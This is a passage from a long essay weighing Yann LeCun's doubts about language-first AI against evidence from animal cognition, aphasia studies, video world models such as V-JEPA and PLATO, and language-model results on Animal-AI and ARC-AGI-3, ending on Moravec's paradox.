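So humans are not the only animals that can accurately copy something they couldn't invent. But in the bee experiment, people invented the technique and trained the first bees to use it. A ratchet also requires animals to produce improvements themselves and then improve on those. The best candidates are wild chimpanzees, which crack nuts with natural hammers, fish for termites underground and extract honey from nests. After more than 30 years of field research, Christophe Boesch argued that differences in these techniques between sites suggest each community had added steps to a shared repertoire. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes this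 argument seriously but notes that the history is inferred, since nobody watched the steps being added.

There is also evidence that ape tools are not very hard to invent. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* found that small children can come up with the apes' techniques unaided, so an ape might not need generations of accumulated improvements to do so either. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, reasonably concluded in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists, but that the puzzle-box results don't show it is totally absent in chimpanzees.

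### Whether thought needs language

Language could make the difference by giving people a new way to think, or only by letting them pass on what they think. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) defend the second view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, with much better evidence than LeCun's example of the rotated water bottle.

Some of the evidence that much of thought does not depend on language comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia cannot form or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic and algebra, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. The rest comes from brain scans of healthy people. A set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds whenever people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. The same areas respond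 little when people do mathematics or logic, read computer code or think about other minds, all of which rely on other brain networks.

The separation isn't complete. In one experiment that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, pictures of events activated the language areas, though less than sentences about the same events. But people with severe aphasia understood the pictures as well as people without it, so the areas weren't necessary for the task.

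Conversely, some people with genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but close to typical language, and some people reason badly after a brain injury but speak normally. Fluency is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning in humans. This supports the more modest half of the insufficiency claim, but only by analogy, because language models differ from people with brain injuries.

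People with aphasia usually had decades of language before they lost it, so they may have needed it to develop their reasoning, even if they no longer need it to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues reply to this objection that in young children, the brain's language areas are already separate from those for reasoning. But the evidence they cite is from children of about four, who have been talking for years. They admit that nobody knows how these areas change between six months and three years, when children learn their first words.

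Fedorenko and her colleagues' better reply concerns deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign. Some of these children have little or no access to language for years, yet they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and work out chains of cause and effect. However, the deprivation harms many aspects of their thinking, and some kinds of reasoning develop late. Fedorenko's group attributes the harm to missing information, because children learn so much about the world from what people tell them. That may be right, but the children would also fall behind if language were a useful tool for thinking, and we can't tell from the delays alone which explanation is correct. These children also grow up in houses full of tools, among people who point and demonstrate, so they have some access to culture without language.

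Language plays a more direct role in experiments with relational words. A relation such as "same" or "bigger" isn't a property of any single object, and small children often miss it. Calling the larger of two objects "daddy" and the smaller one "baby" draws their attention to size, and they can then solve problems that depend on it. Teaching children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" can have a similar effect. Language may also affect how children think about space. Herrmann and colleagues mention a finding that young children prefer to orient themselves as great apes do, while older children follow the habits of their culture, probably including its way of talking about space.

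Number words are the clearest example. At two and a half, children judge quantities about as well as chimpanzees do, so the counting and arithmetic that come later must depend heavily on teaching. A word like "nine" lets a child replace a set of objects with one symbol. Fedorenko and colleagues accept this but reply that the numeral 9 serves the same purpose, and that people can use numerals without their language areas. This preserves their claim about language in the narrow sense, but the numeral is still a cultural invention that a child has to learn from other people.

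In a published rejoinder, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull takes the opposite position on nearly everything. He argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. He bases this on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so it is hard to say what he would accept as evidence against it, but people with aphasia who can do algebra seem to be such evidence.

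Thought doesn't depend on language, but words and other symbols make some kinds of thinking much easier, particularly while children are learning. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves think that humans would probably not have succeeded as a species without cumulative culture, and that language made this culture possible.

### What this means for a machine trained on text

The cultural account is the best defence of language-first AI. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If they are right, a large part of human intelligence lies in what people pass on, much of which they have written down. A network trained on that record starts with material that no nonhuman animal has been able to use.

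A chimpanzee raised in a human home would take in roughly as much through its eyes as LeCun's four-year-old, and it would not go on to learn algebra. The child may well need those 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, but they can't be what separates the two. The difference comes from either the brain that receives the data or help from other people, and probably both.

The brain scans also don't rule out a network learning to reason from text. People don't use their language areas to read computer code or do mathematics, yet LeCun now accepts that language models work for both. Where the human brain does each kind of thinking is evidently a poor guide to what a machine can learn by predicting text, because people write down the results of their thinking wherever in the brain it happens.

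But the record often leaves out basic physical skills, and this gap is LeCun's best reply. Herrmann and colleagues compare a two-year-old's grasp of the physical world to that of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived about six million years ago. Estimates for the origin of language run from 100,000 to a million years ago. So everyone who has contributed to human culture, and everyone they were addressing, could already handle objects at least as well as an ape. A child who can see a button and push it only needs to be told "Push that button there." Writers rarely explain what every reader can already do. Much of culture was also never put into words, as shown by the children who copied a tower just by looking at it.

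This suggests where text will be least informative and where a machine would need something else to make progress, though it doesn't prove that a machine has to acquire these skills first or in the same way. A language model, like a programmer, can change one line of a program and run it to see whether it got faster. But to find out whether a change to a bow makes it shoot farther, someone has to shoot it, although a machine without hands could ask a person to do that.

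## Machines that learn physics from video

Writers seldom explain that a cup can't pass through a table, so a machine might learn this better from watching video than from reading. LeCun proposes this as an alternative to learning from language. He and his former colleagues at Meta have built networks that learn by predicting the missing parts of videos, without any text.

When Meta announced V-JEPA, the best known of these networks, it compared it to an infant or a cat that knocks things off a table and learns that what goes up must come down. Meta called this Newton's third law, but that law is about forces coming in equal and opposite pairs. The comparison is also awkward because V-JEPA only watches, while the cat learns by acting.

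### Surprise as a number

Psychologists have to guess from a long look that an infant expected something else. With a network that predicts video, researchers can compare the prediction directly with what happened. They call the difference surprise, although it is only a measure of error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, define it at time t as

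Sₜ = ‖p(f(V₁)) − g(V₂)‖₁

V₁ is a short run of frames starting at time t, and V₂ is the run that follows. An encoder f turns V₁ into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor p uses this to predict the representation of V₂, and a second encoder, g, computes the actual one. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. A video's score is the average of Sₜ over the whole video, and the network passes if the impossible video in a pair scores higher than the possible one.

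In an example from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a silver ball rolls down a path. In one pair of videos, a brick blocks the way. If the network has learned that solid things block one another, it will predict that the ball changes course, so its error will be low if the ball does so and high if the ball goes straight through the brick. In the other pair there is no brick, so going straight is possible and changing course is not. A network that simply predicted changes of course poorly would get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, and score 50%.

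The difference in surprise between impossible and possible videos can be tiny. In Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Scores within each group typically varied by more than this difference, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Comparing two nearly identical videos removes most of this variation. Judging a single video is much harder, and the highest value of Sₜ works better for this than the average.

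### PLATO, which tracks objects

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an early success with PLATO, a system built around the idea that infants divide what they see into separate objects. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues described it in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022).

PLATO's first part compresses the image of each object into a code of 16 numbers. Its second part predicts each object's next code from that object's past codes and its interactions with the other objects. PLATO then turns the predicted codes back into a picture. Unlike V-JEPA, it measures surprise as the squared difference between the pixels of that picture and those of the real frame.

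The training videos showed computer-generated objects rolling, colliding, falling and disappearing behind curtains, but never the events in the test. In one test, a ball rolled behind one pillar and came out from behind a second without appearing in the gap between them. Piloto and colleagues made each impossible video by joining pieces of possible ones at a frame they shared. Every pair of neighbouring frames also occurred in a possible video, so only a system that remembered earlier frames could detect the problem.

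PLATO picked out the impossible videos 89% of the time for continuous paths, 73% for changes of direction, 72% for solidity, 68% for objects continuing to exist and 66% for objects keeping their properties. A comparison network with a single code for the whole scene got 71% for continuous paths, 69% for changes of direction and about 50% for the other three. Without retraining, PLATO also passed another group's tests, including a version of the rotating screen that Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman had shown to infants.

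Piloto and colleagues found good results with as little as 28 hours of video, but that figure covers only the second part of the system. It is also supposed to be a sixth of the full set of videos, which they estimate at 52 days, and a sixth of that would be nearly nine days. More importantly, the dataset included the outline of every object and identified each one throughout the video. PLATO did learn how objects behave, since it failed without training, but it didn't have to discover that there were objects. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that learning from experience goes far but has limits.

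### V-JEPA, which predicts representations

V-JEPA learns from ordinary video without being given outlines of objects. During training, software hides large blocks of each video, and the network predicts the representation of the hidden parts from the rest. The representation can leave out unpredictable detail, like the summaries in LeCun's world models.

A network trained this way could predict perfectly and learn nothing by giving every video the same representation. To prevent this, the developers set the weights (the adjustable numbers) of the second encoder, g, to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than training g directly.

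Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos, none of which it had seen in training. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP, a broader simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. Untrained copies of the network, a network that predicted pixels, and two language models that take in video all did little better than chance. The language models were prompted to name the impossible video, and one of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not choose 10–15% of the time, which counted as an error.

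*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that the impossible videos in IntPhys contain a visible trace where clips were spliced together. A detector that doesn't model objects or motion could use this trace to solve all but 12 of 6,480 pairs. V-JEPA may not have relied on the trace to score 98%, but a high score on the original test is no longer good evidence that a network has learned physics.

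The results on GRASP and InfLevel don't have this problem, and they show a real but uneven ability. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects need support, against 58% for untrained networks, and 75% on gravity, against 55%. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, which put it at a disadvantage on InfLevel's solidity test because that test requires information from an earlier clip.

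Garrido and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that core knowledge must be built in. V-JEPA shows that a network can learn some expectations about objects by watching, without words or a built-in concept of an object. But infants seem to expect objects to be solid about two months before they expect unsupported ones to fall, whereas V-JEPA learned about support easily and solidity hardly at all. PLATO, which had a built-in concept of objects, did much better on solidity. The tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but this pattern roughly fits Spelke's view that solidity is a core principle and that knowledge of falling comes from experience.

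### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

V-JEPA has no f(s, a), because it predicts what will happen without taking a robot's actions as input. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) added actions in a second stage of training.

They first trained a larger encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each frame came with the gripper's position, its angle and how far open it was. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the gripper.

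To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a representation, z_goal. The software then looks for the movement a that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

P is the new predictor, s is the state of the gripper and z is the representation of the present scene. The software generates 800 random movements, keeps the ones predicted to end closest to the goal, and generates another batch similar to those. It repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again.

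Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations. The table gives averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
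| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The best evidence for LeCun's approach in this line of work comes from a network that learned mostly by watching video. It needed very little robot data to move objects in rooms it had never seen, and nobody trained it for the particular tasks or gave it rewards. A rival system based on Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up an object and put it elsewhere.

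But it is a very limited kind of planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system looked only one movement ahead, and no movement could exceed about 13 centimetres. For the last two tasks, people also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They had therefore already divided the task into steps, which is the part of planning that LeCun's traveller from New York to Paris has to do first. (The intermediate pictures may be why the arm did better at moving a box than at merely grasping one, though with so few trials it could be luck.)

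The system took 16 seconds to choose each movement, so the 18 movements allowed for moving an object took nearly five minutes. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. Assran and colleagues suggest that people could eventually state goals in words instead of pictures. That would add language to the system, but only as a way of giving it instructions.

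### A harder test

Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, designed IntPhys 2 because the original test had become too easy. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and backgrounds, and in many of them the camera moves. They test networks on four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and cannot pass through one another. In every scene something goes out of sight for a while, so a network has to remember it.

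| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores for the main set are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) got 52% with what appears to be the same version of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 also scored hardly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at this level of difficulty the test gives no reason to prefer video prediction to a language-first model.

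Poor memory may explain part of the failure. A network that has forgotten the brick can't detect that the ball went through it, even if it has learned that solid objects block each other. To look for knowledge that a network's performance doesn't show, researchers have trained small classifiers, known as probes, to tell possible from impossible videos using the network's internal representations. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several networks, including V-JEPA 2 and some video generators, were right about 55% to 68% of the time. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) found about 58% for V-JEPA 2. The representations hold some information about what is physically possible, but not a good knowledge of physics that a better test would reveal.

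The measure of surprise has its own weaknesses. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* points out that an average over the whole picture may reflect a difference far from the impossible event, and proposes measuring the error only where and when the event becomes visible. Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame and found that the curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, so a little noise could determine which had the higher average.

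### Watching more, or watching like a child

Internet clips are mostly filmed by adults for adults, so Su and colleagues also tested whether networks fail because they are trained on the wrong videos. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA network trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on thousands of times as much video, scored 52%.

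This is a problem for LeCun's calculation about the four-year-old. V-JEPA 2's million hours of video are more than 60 times the 16,000 hours the child has been awake. Even as the small pictures the network processes, at about four frames a second, its training videos come to roughly 25 times the child's 10¹⁴ bytes. If the amount of visual data mattered most, V-JEPA 2 should have an excellent grasp of solid objects.

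Watching a great deal of video has not been enough for these networks, so something else must be missing. Su and colleagues suspect that it is action, a possibility Garrido and colleagues also raise. Children move their heads and hands and see what changes, which a network can't do when it watches someone else's video. Action may well matter for learning about collisions and tool use, but infants' early expectations about solidity don't seem to come from practice with their hands. A better architecture or some built-in notion of objects could also make the difference.

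### AMI Labs and the work of 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. French Tech Journal (2026) reported that Mahmoud Assran, the first author of *V-JEPA 2*, has joined it. His co-author Michael Rabbat, who has also joined, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" but declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The approach can therefore be judged only by research papers from LeCun and various collaborators, because there is no AMI product.

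One of these, *LeWorldModel* (2026), describes a small world model that learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels. French Tech Journal reports that the model has about 15 million parameters, compared with about a billion in V-JEPA 2's largest encoder, and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. In three simple simulated environments, the model's surprise rose when an object jumped to a random place. This is a much easier test than PLATO's, because the jump is obvious from two neighbouring frames.

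Other projects address weaknesses that showed up with the robot arm. One stacks two world models that work on different timescales, so that the slower one could set intermediate goals for the faster one and people wouldn't have to supply the pictures. Another weakness is that a world model usually stays fixed after training, so plans can fail when conditions change. A cat trained on Earth would face the same problem on the Moon. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), present a model that keeps adapting while in use.

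In a study posted on 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This would support learning from video, or at least count against relying on size, but it matters for LeCun's argument only if the better picture leads to better predictions and plans. No video model had made much progress on IntPhys 2 by November. *Predicting Sight and Sound* introduced a model that learns from sound as well as pictures. The model did best on a repaired version of the original IntPhys, but on IntPhys 2 it stayed near chance, as did every other model in the comparison.

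### Compared with an infant or a cat

The human scores on IntPhys 2 come from annotators who could follow written instructions, so they don't show that the networks are worse than infants. Infants might not score very well either. If looking times roughly follow a bell curve, the average effect in the meta-analysis by Kunin and her colleagues implies that a single infant would look longer at the impossible event only about 60% of the time, which is close to V-JEPA 2's score. Unlike a network, however, infants get tired and distracted, which hides some of what they know. The probes also examined the network's internals, not just its behaviour, and still found little.

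These tests cover a narrow range of physics, mostly whether rigid objects vanish, change, jump or pass through one another within a few seconds. A cat also has to deal with branches that bend, prey that dodges and its own weight. V-JEPA 2's arm handled cups and boxes on a table, with a two-fingered gripper and several minutes for each object. That is little evidence of whether the method could control a body that has to react in a fraction of a second.

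An infant's planning is a fairer comparison with V-JEPA 2's, because both are slow and clumsy. A nine-month-old who pulls away a cloth to reach a toy has to find that step without being shown a picture of the cloth out of the way. V-JEPA 2 can probably grasp a cup more reliably than the infant, but without pictures of the intermediate steps it has no good way to work out that it should move something else first.

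## Language models on tasks that need no language

V-JEPA 2 could move a cup, but people had to split the job into steps for it. A language model can write the steps for almost any household job, but this proves little because somebody has probably described the job online. Testing the insufficiency claim requires problems like those researchers give to infants and apes, where the solver has to work out an unfamiliar situation and a large vocabulary doesn't help.

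### The Animal-AI arena

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory for such problems. The player is a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as itself, and it scores by touching green or yellow balls before time runs out. Researchers based its 900 tasks on experiments with animals and sorted them into ten levels. At the first level, the player only has to find a ball and roll up to it. Later levels add walls to go around, some of them transparent like the barrier that three cats failed to get past. Levels after those add balls that go out of sight and blocks that the player can use as tools.

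*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 59 children aged six to ten on 40 of these tasks. The children did better at every level. The models passed some tasks in the first two levels but few after that, and showing them a worked example made no clear difference.

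The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, as Mecattaf and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The children could change direction at any moment. A model had to write a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and saw one picture when the script had finished, so it could turn past a ball without seeing it. It could write at most 30 scripts per task, and it started every task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one arena to the next. The models often narrowly missed the ball and had to turn round, which looks more like bad steering than ignorance of how objects behave. The study showed that the models of 2024 couldn't do these tasks, but it didn't establish the reason.

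### Questions about pictures and videos

Multiple-choice questions can test a model without requiring it to steer. For *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 such questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities that children develop at different ages, and tested 230 models on them. In one kind of question, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to choose the cup that hides the ball. The table shows scores on six of the abilities for GPT-4o and for o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

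| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| Understanding intentions | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% |

The models did best on abilities that children develop late. Bigger models were better at these, but size made much less difference on most of the early abilities, and bigger models were worse at working out what someone else can see. The high scores for tools are weaker evidence than they seem, because people write a lot about which tool suits which job.

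Li and colleagues also tested whether correct answers came from understanding. They changed the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Almost no model did equally well on both versions. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, as one would expect if they were answering from familiarity.

This is good evidence that those models had gaps that a typical adult doesn't have, but weaker evidence that they lacked the knowledge altogether, since adding a short description of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues also conclude that making models bigger can't fill the gaps. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025, and developers have since changed how models are trained as well as their size.

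### A robot and a toy penguin

For *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) let GPT-5.1 steer a small two-wheeled robot in a real room in November 2025. After each camera picture, the model chose whether to drive forwards, reverse or turn. It touched a toy penguin in four of five trials and knocked it over in two.

In one trial the robot drove so far forward that the penguin was no longer in the picture. The model correctly turned left to find it. In another trial it hit the toy, backed away to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again. Spinelli and Martins see signs of a world model here. That may be right, although the model could reread its earlier notes, which placed the penguin on the left. In the first of these trials it later lost the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the background.

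The model steered poorly. It tended to drive forwards with the penguin off to one side, correct the angle slightly and drive again, so the robot approached in a spiral. The study did not compare the model with anything simpler, and a short program that turned towards a patch of the right colour might have touched the penguin just as often.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests planning while requiring almost no steering. It is a set of 135 computer games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on core knowledge, in roughly Spelke's sense: objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, basic physics, and things that pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

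The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. It can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, depending on the game. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level it completes,

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number taken by a middling performer among the people who finished that level. A player that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. There is a cap on the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. The designers also checked that up to a million random moves would not complete any level except the easy first one. The sceptic's usual explanation for a clever crow, that it stumbled on the answer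 through trial and error, is therefore much less plausible here.

ARC Prize states that people can solve all the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above typical human performance.

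In March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly later models failed. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Within six moves, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed what the relevant keys did, but it never combined them into a plan. In another game, it wrongly believed that a click teleported its character. Acting on that belief happened to work on the first level but made it fail the second. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the old arcade game Breakout.

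The accidental win resembles the trap-tube results, where an animal got the food by following a rule unrelated to what a pit does. In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 strongly supported the modest half of the insufficiency claim, because the models could write fluently about a game they did not know how to play.

### From under 1% to 100%

The scores then rose faster than almost any other benchmark's. The table shows OpenAI's models on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

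| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 100% score. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score needed the adapted setup. The 70.3% figure also comes from ARC Prize, and Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

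The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard setup discarded this reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

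Psychologists similarly argued over whether chimpanzees failed Povinelli's rake tests because they didn't understand the problem or only because they couldn't cope with the apparatus. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's answer that settings available to every customer are fair, but software designed for the benchmark is not. That seems right. People playing the games could remember their thoughts from a minute earlier, so the adapted score is the better guide to whether a model can discover rules and plan. The standard score is still useful for comparing models and for showing how much they depend on a good memory.

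Memory seems to explain much of the gap. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup and 35.2% in the standard one.

Memory doesn't explain the whole rise since July. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison is misleading because the setups differ. Even in the standard setup, though, the score rose eightfold in two months. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished.

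By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%. Other fluent models remained close to zero, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. But a model with a low score may be capable of more. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) got 75.6% on a competition leaderboard with a compressed open-source model running on one graphics card. Frieder's software has the model test guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then record in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. The software is designed for the benchmark, so by Chollet's standard the result doesn't measure general ability, but it does show how much good note-taking can help a modest model.

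Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which casts doubt on all these scores. ARC Prize suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, because a Google model used their colour code without being told it. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which reduces the benefit of such training but doesn't eliminate it.

### World models written in symbols

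As it played, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand on where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. ARC Prize also ran it in a setup where it could write programs. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the patrols and a third to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

That is a world model in LeCun's own sense, and GPT-6 Astra used it to plan. By September it could predict the results of its actions in games it had never seen, which LeCun had said in April that almost no AI agents could do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it builds such models, which he has argued for years that AI would need. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of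 trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The strong half of the insufficiency claim, that this kind of training can't produce planning, now looks wrong for planning on a grid. These models learned from much more than plain text, but they are products of the language-first approach that LeCun says will fail. He could reply that he already accepts that language models work where reasoning means manipulating symbols, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that. OpenAI says the models receive each picture as text, and ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry that treats every game as a coding problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, and GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95% on the public games, up from 13%.

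On the grid, every object has an exact position, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes while the model thinks. ARC Prize chose easy controls and a turn-based format to test reasoning rather than reflexes. Someone picking up a cup from a table, by contrast, has to judge its position from an imperfect view, can't know exactly how slippery it is, and has a fraction of a second to react if it starts to slip. A program with the right rules would still need to measure the cup's position and slipperiness, and it couldn't undo a mistake.

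Language models have looked weak in continuous space, but the evidence is getting old. GPT-5.1, which approached the penguin in a spiral, came out before the models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so its steering is a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. The Animal-AI tasks would be a good test of the newer model, particularly if it could steer from moment to moment as the children did. They would not test grip, because the player controls a rolling ball that cannot hold anything.

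## Moravec's explanation and whether the paradox holds

Language models can now work out the rules of a grid game that nobody has explained to them, but handling a slippery cup is a different kind of problem. Moravec's paradox seems to account for the difference, though people use the name for an observation, an explanation and a forecast, and one of these can be right when the others are wrong. Moravec observed that some things people find easy are hard for machines. He explained this by how long the abilities involved have been evolving. The usual forecast is that such things will stay hard well after machines can do a scientist's job.

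The observation was sound when he made it. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. As Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot*, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 his university, Carnegie Mellon, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

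Moravec thought some reasoning was hard for machines too, including common sense. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no understanding of bicycles, people or diseases.

### The thinnest veneer

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience with the world and with surviving in it. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because this much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. In his account, abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult because we have not yet mastered it, while seeing and moving seem easy because our ancestors had to be very good at them.

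This is partly an argument about the standard a machine has to meet. In the 19th century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. The computer did so much better partly because human brains are bad at arithmetic, whereas a robot that catches a ball is measured against an ability that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years.

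Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave a related explanation in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". A programmer can write down the rules of algebra but can't say how she recognises a face. This explanation doesn't depend on how long ago a skill evolved. It applies most strongly to programs that people write by hand, because a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to explain the skill.

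### From the retina to the whole brain

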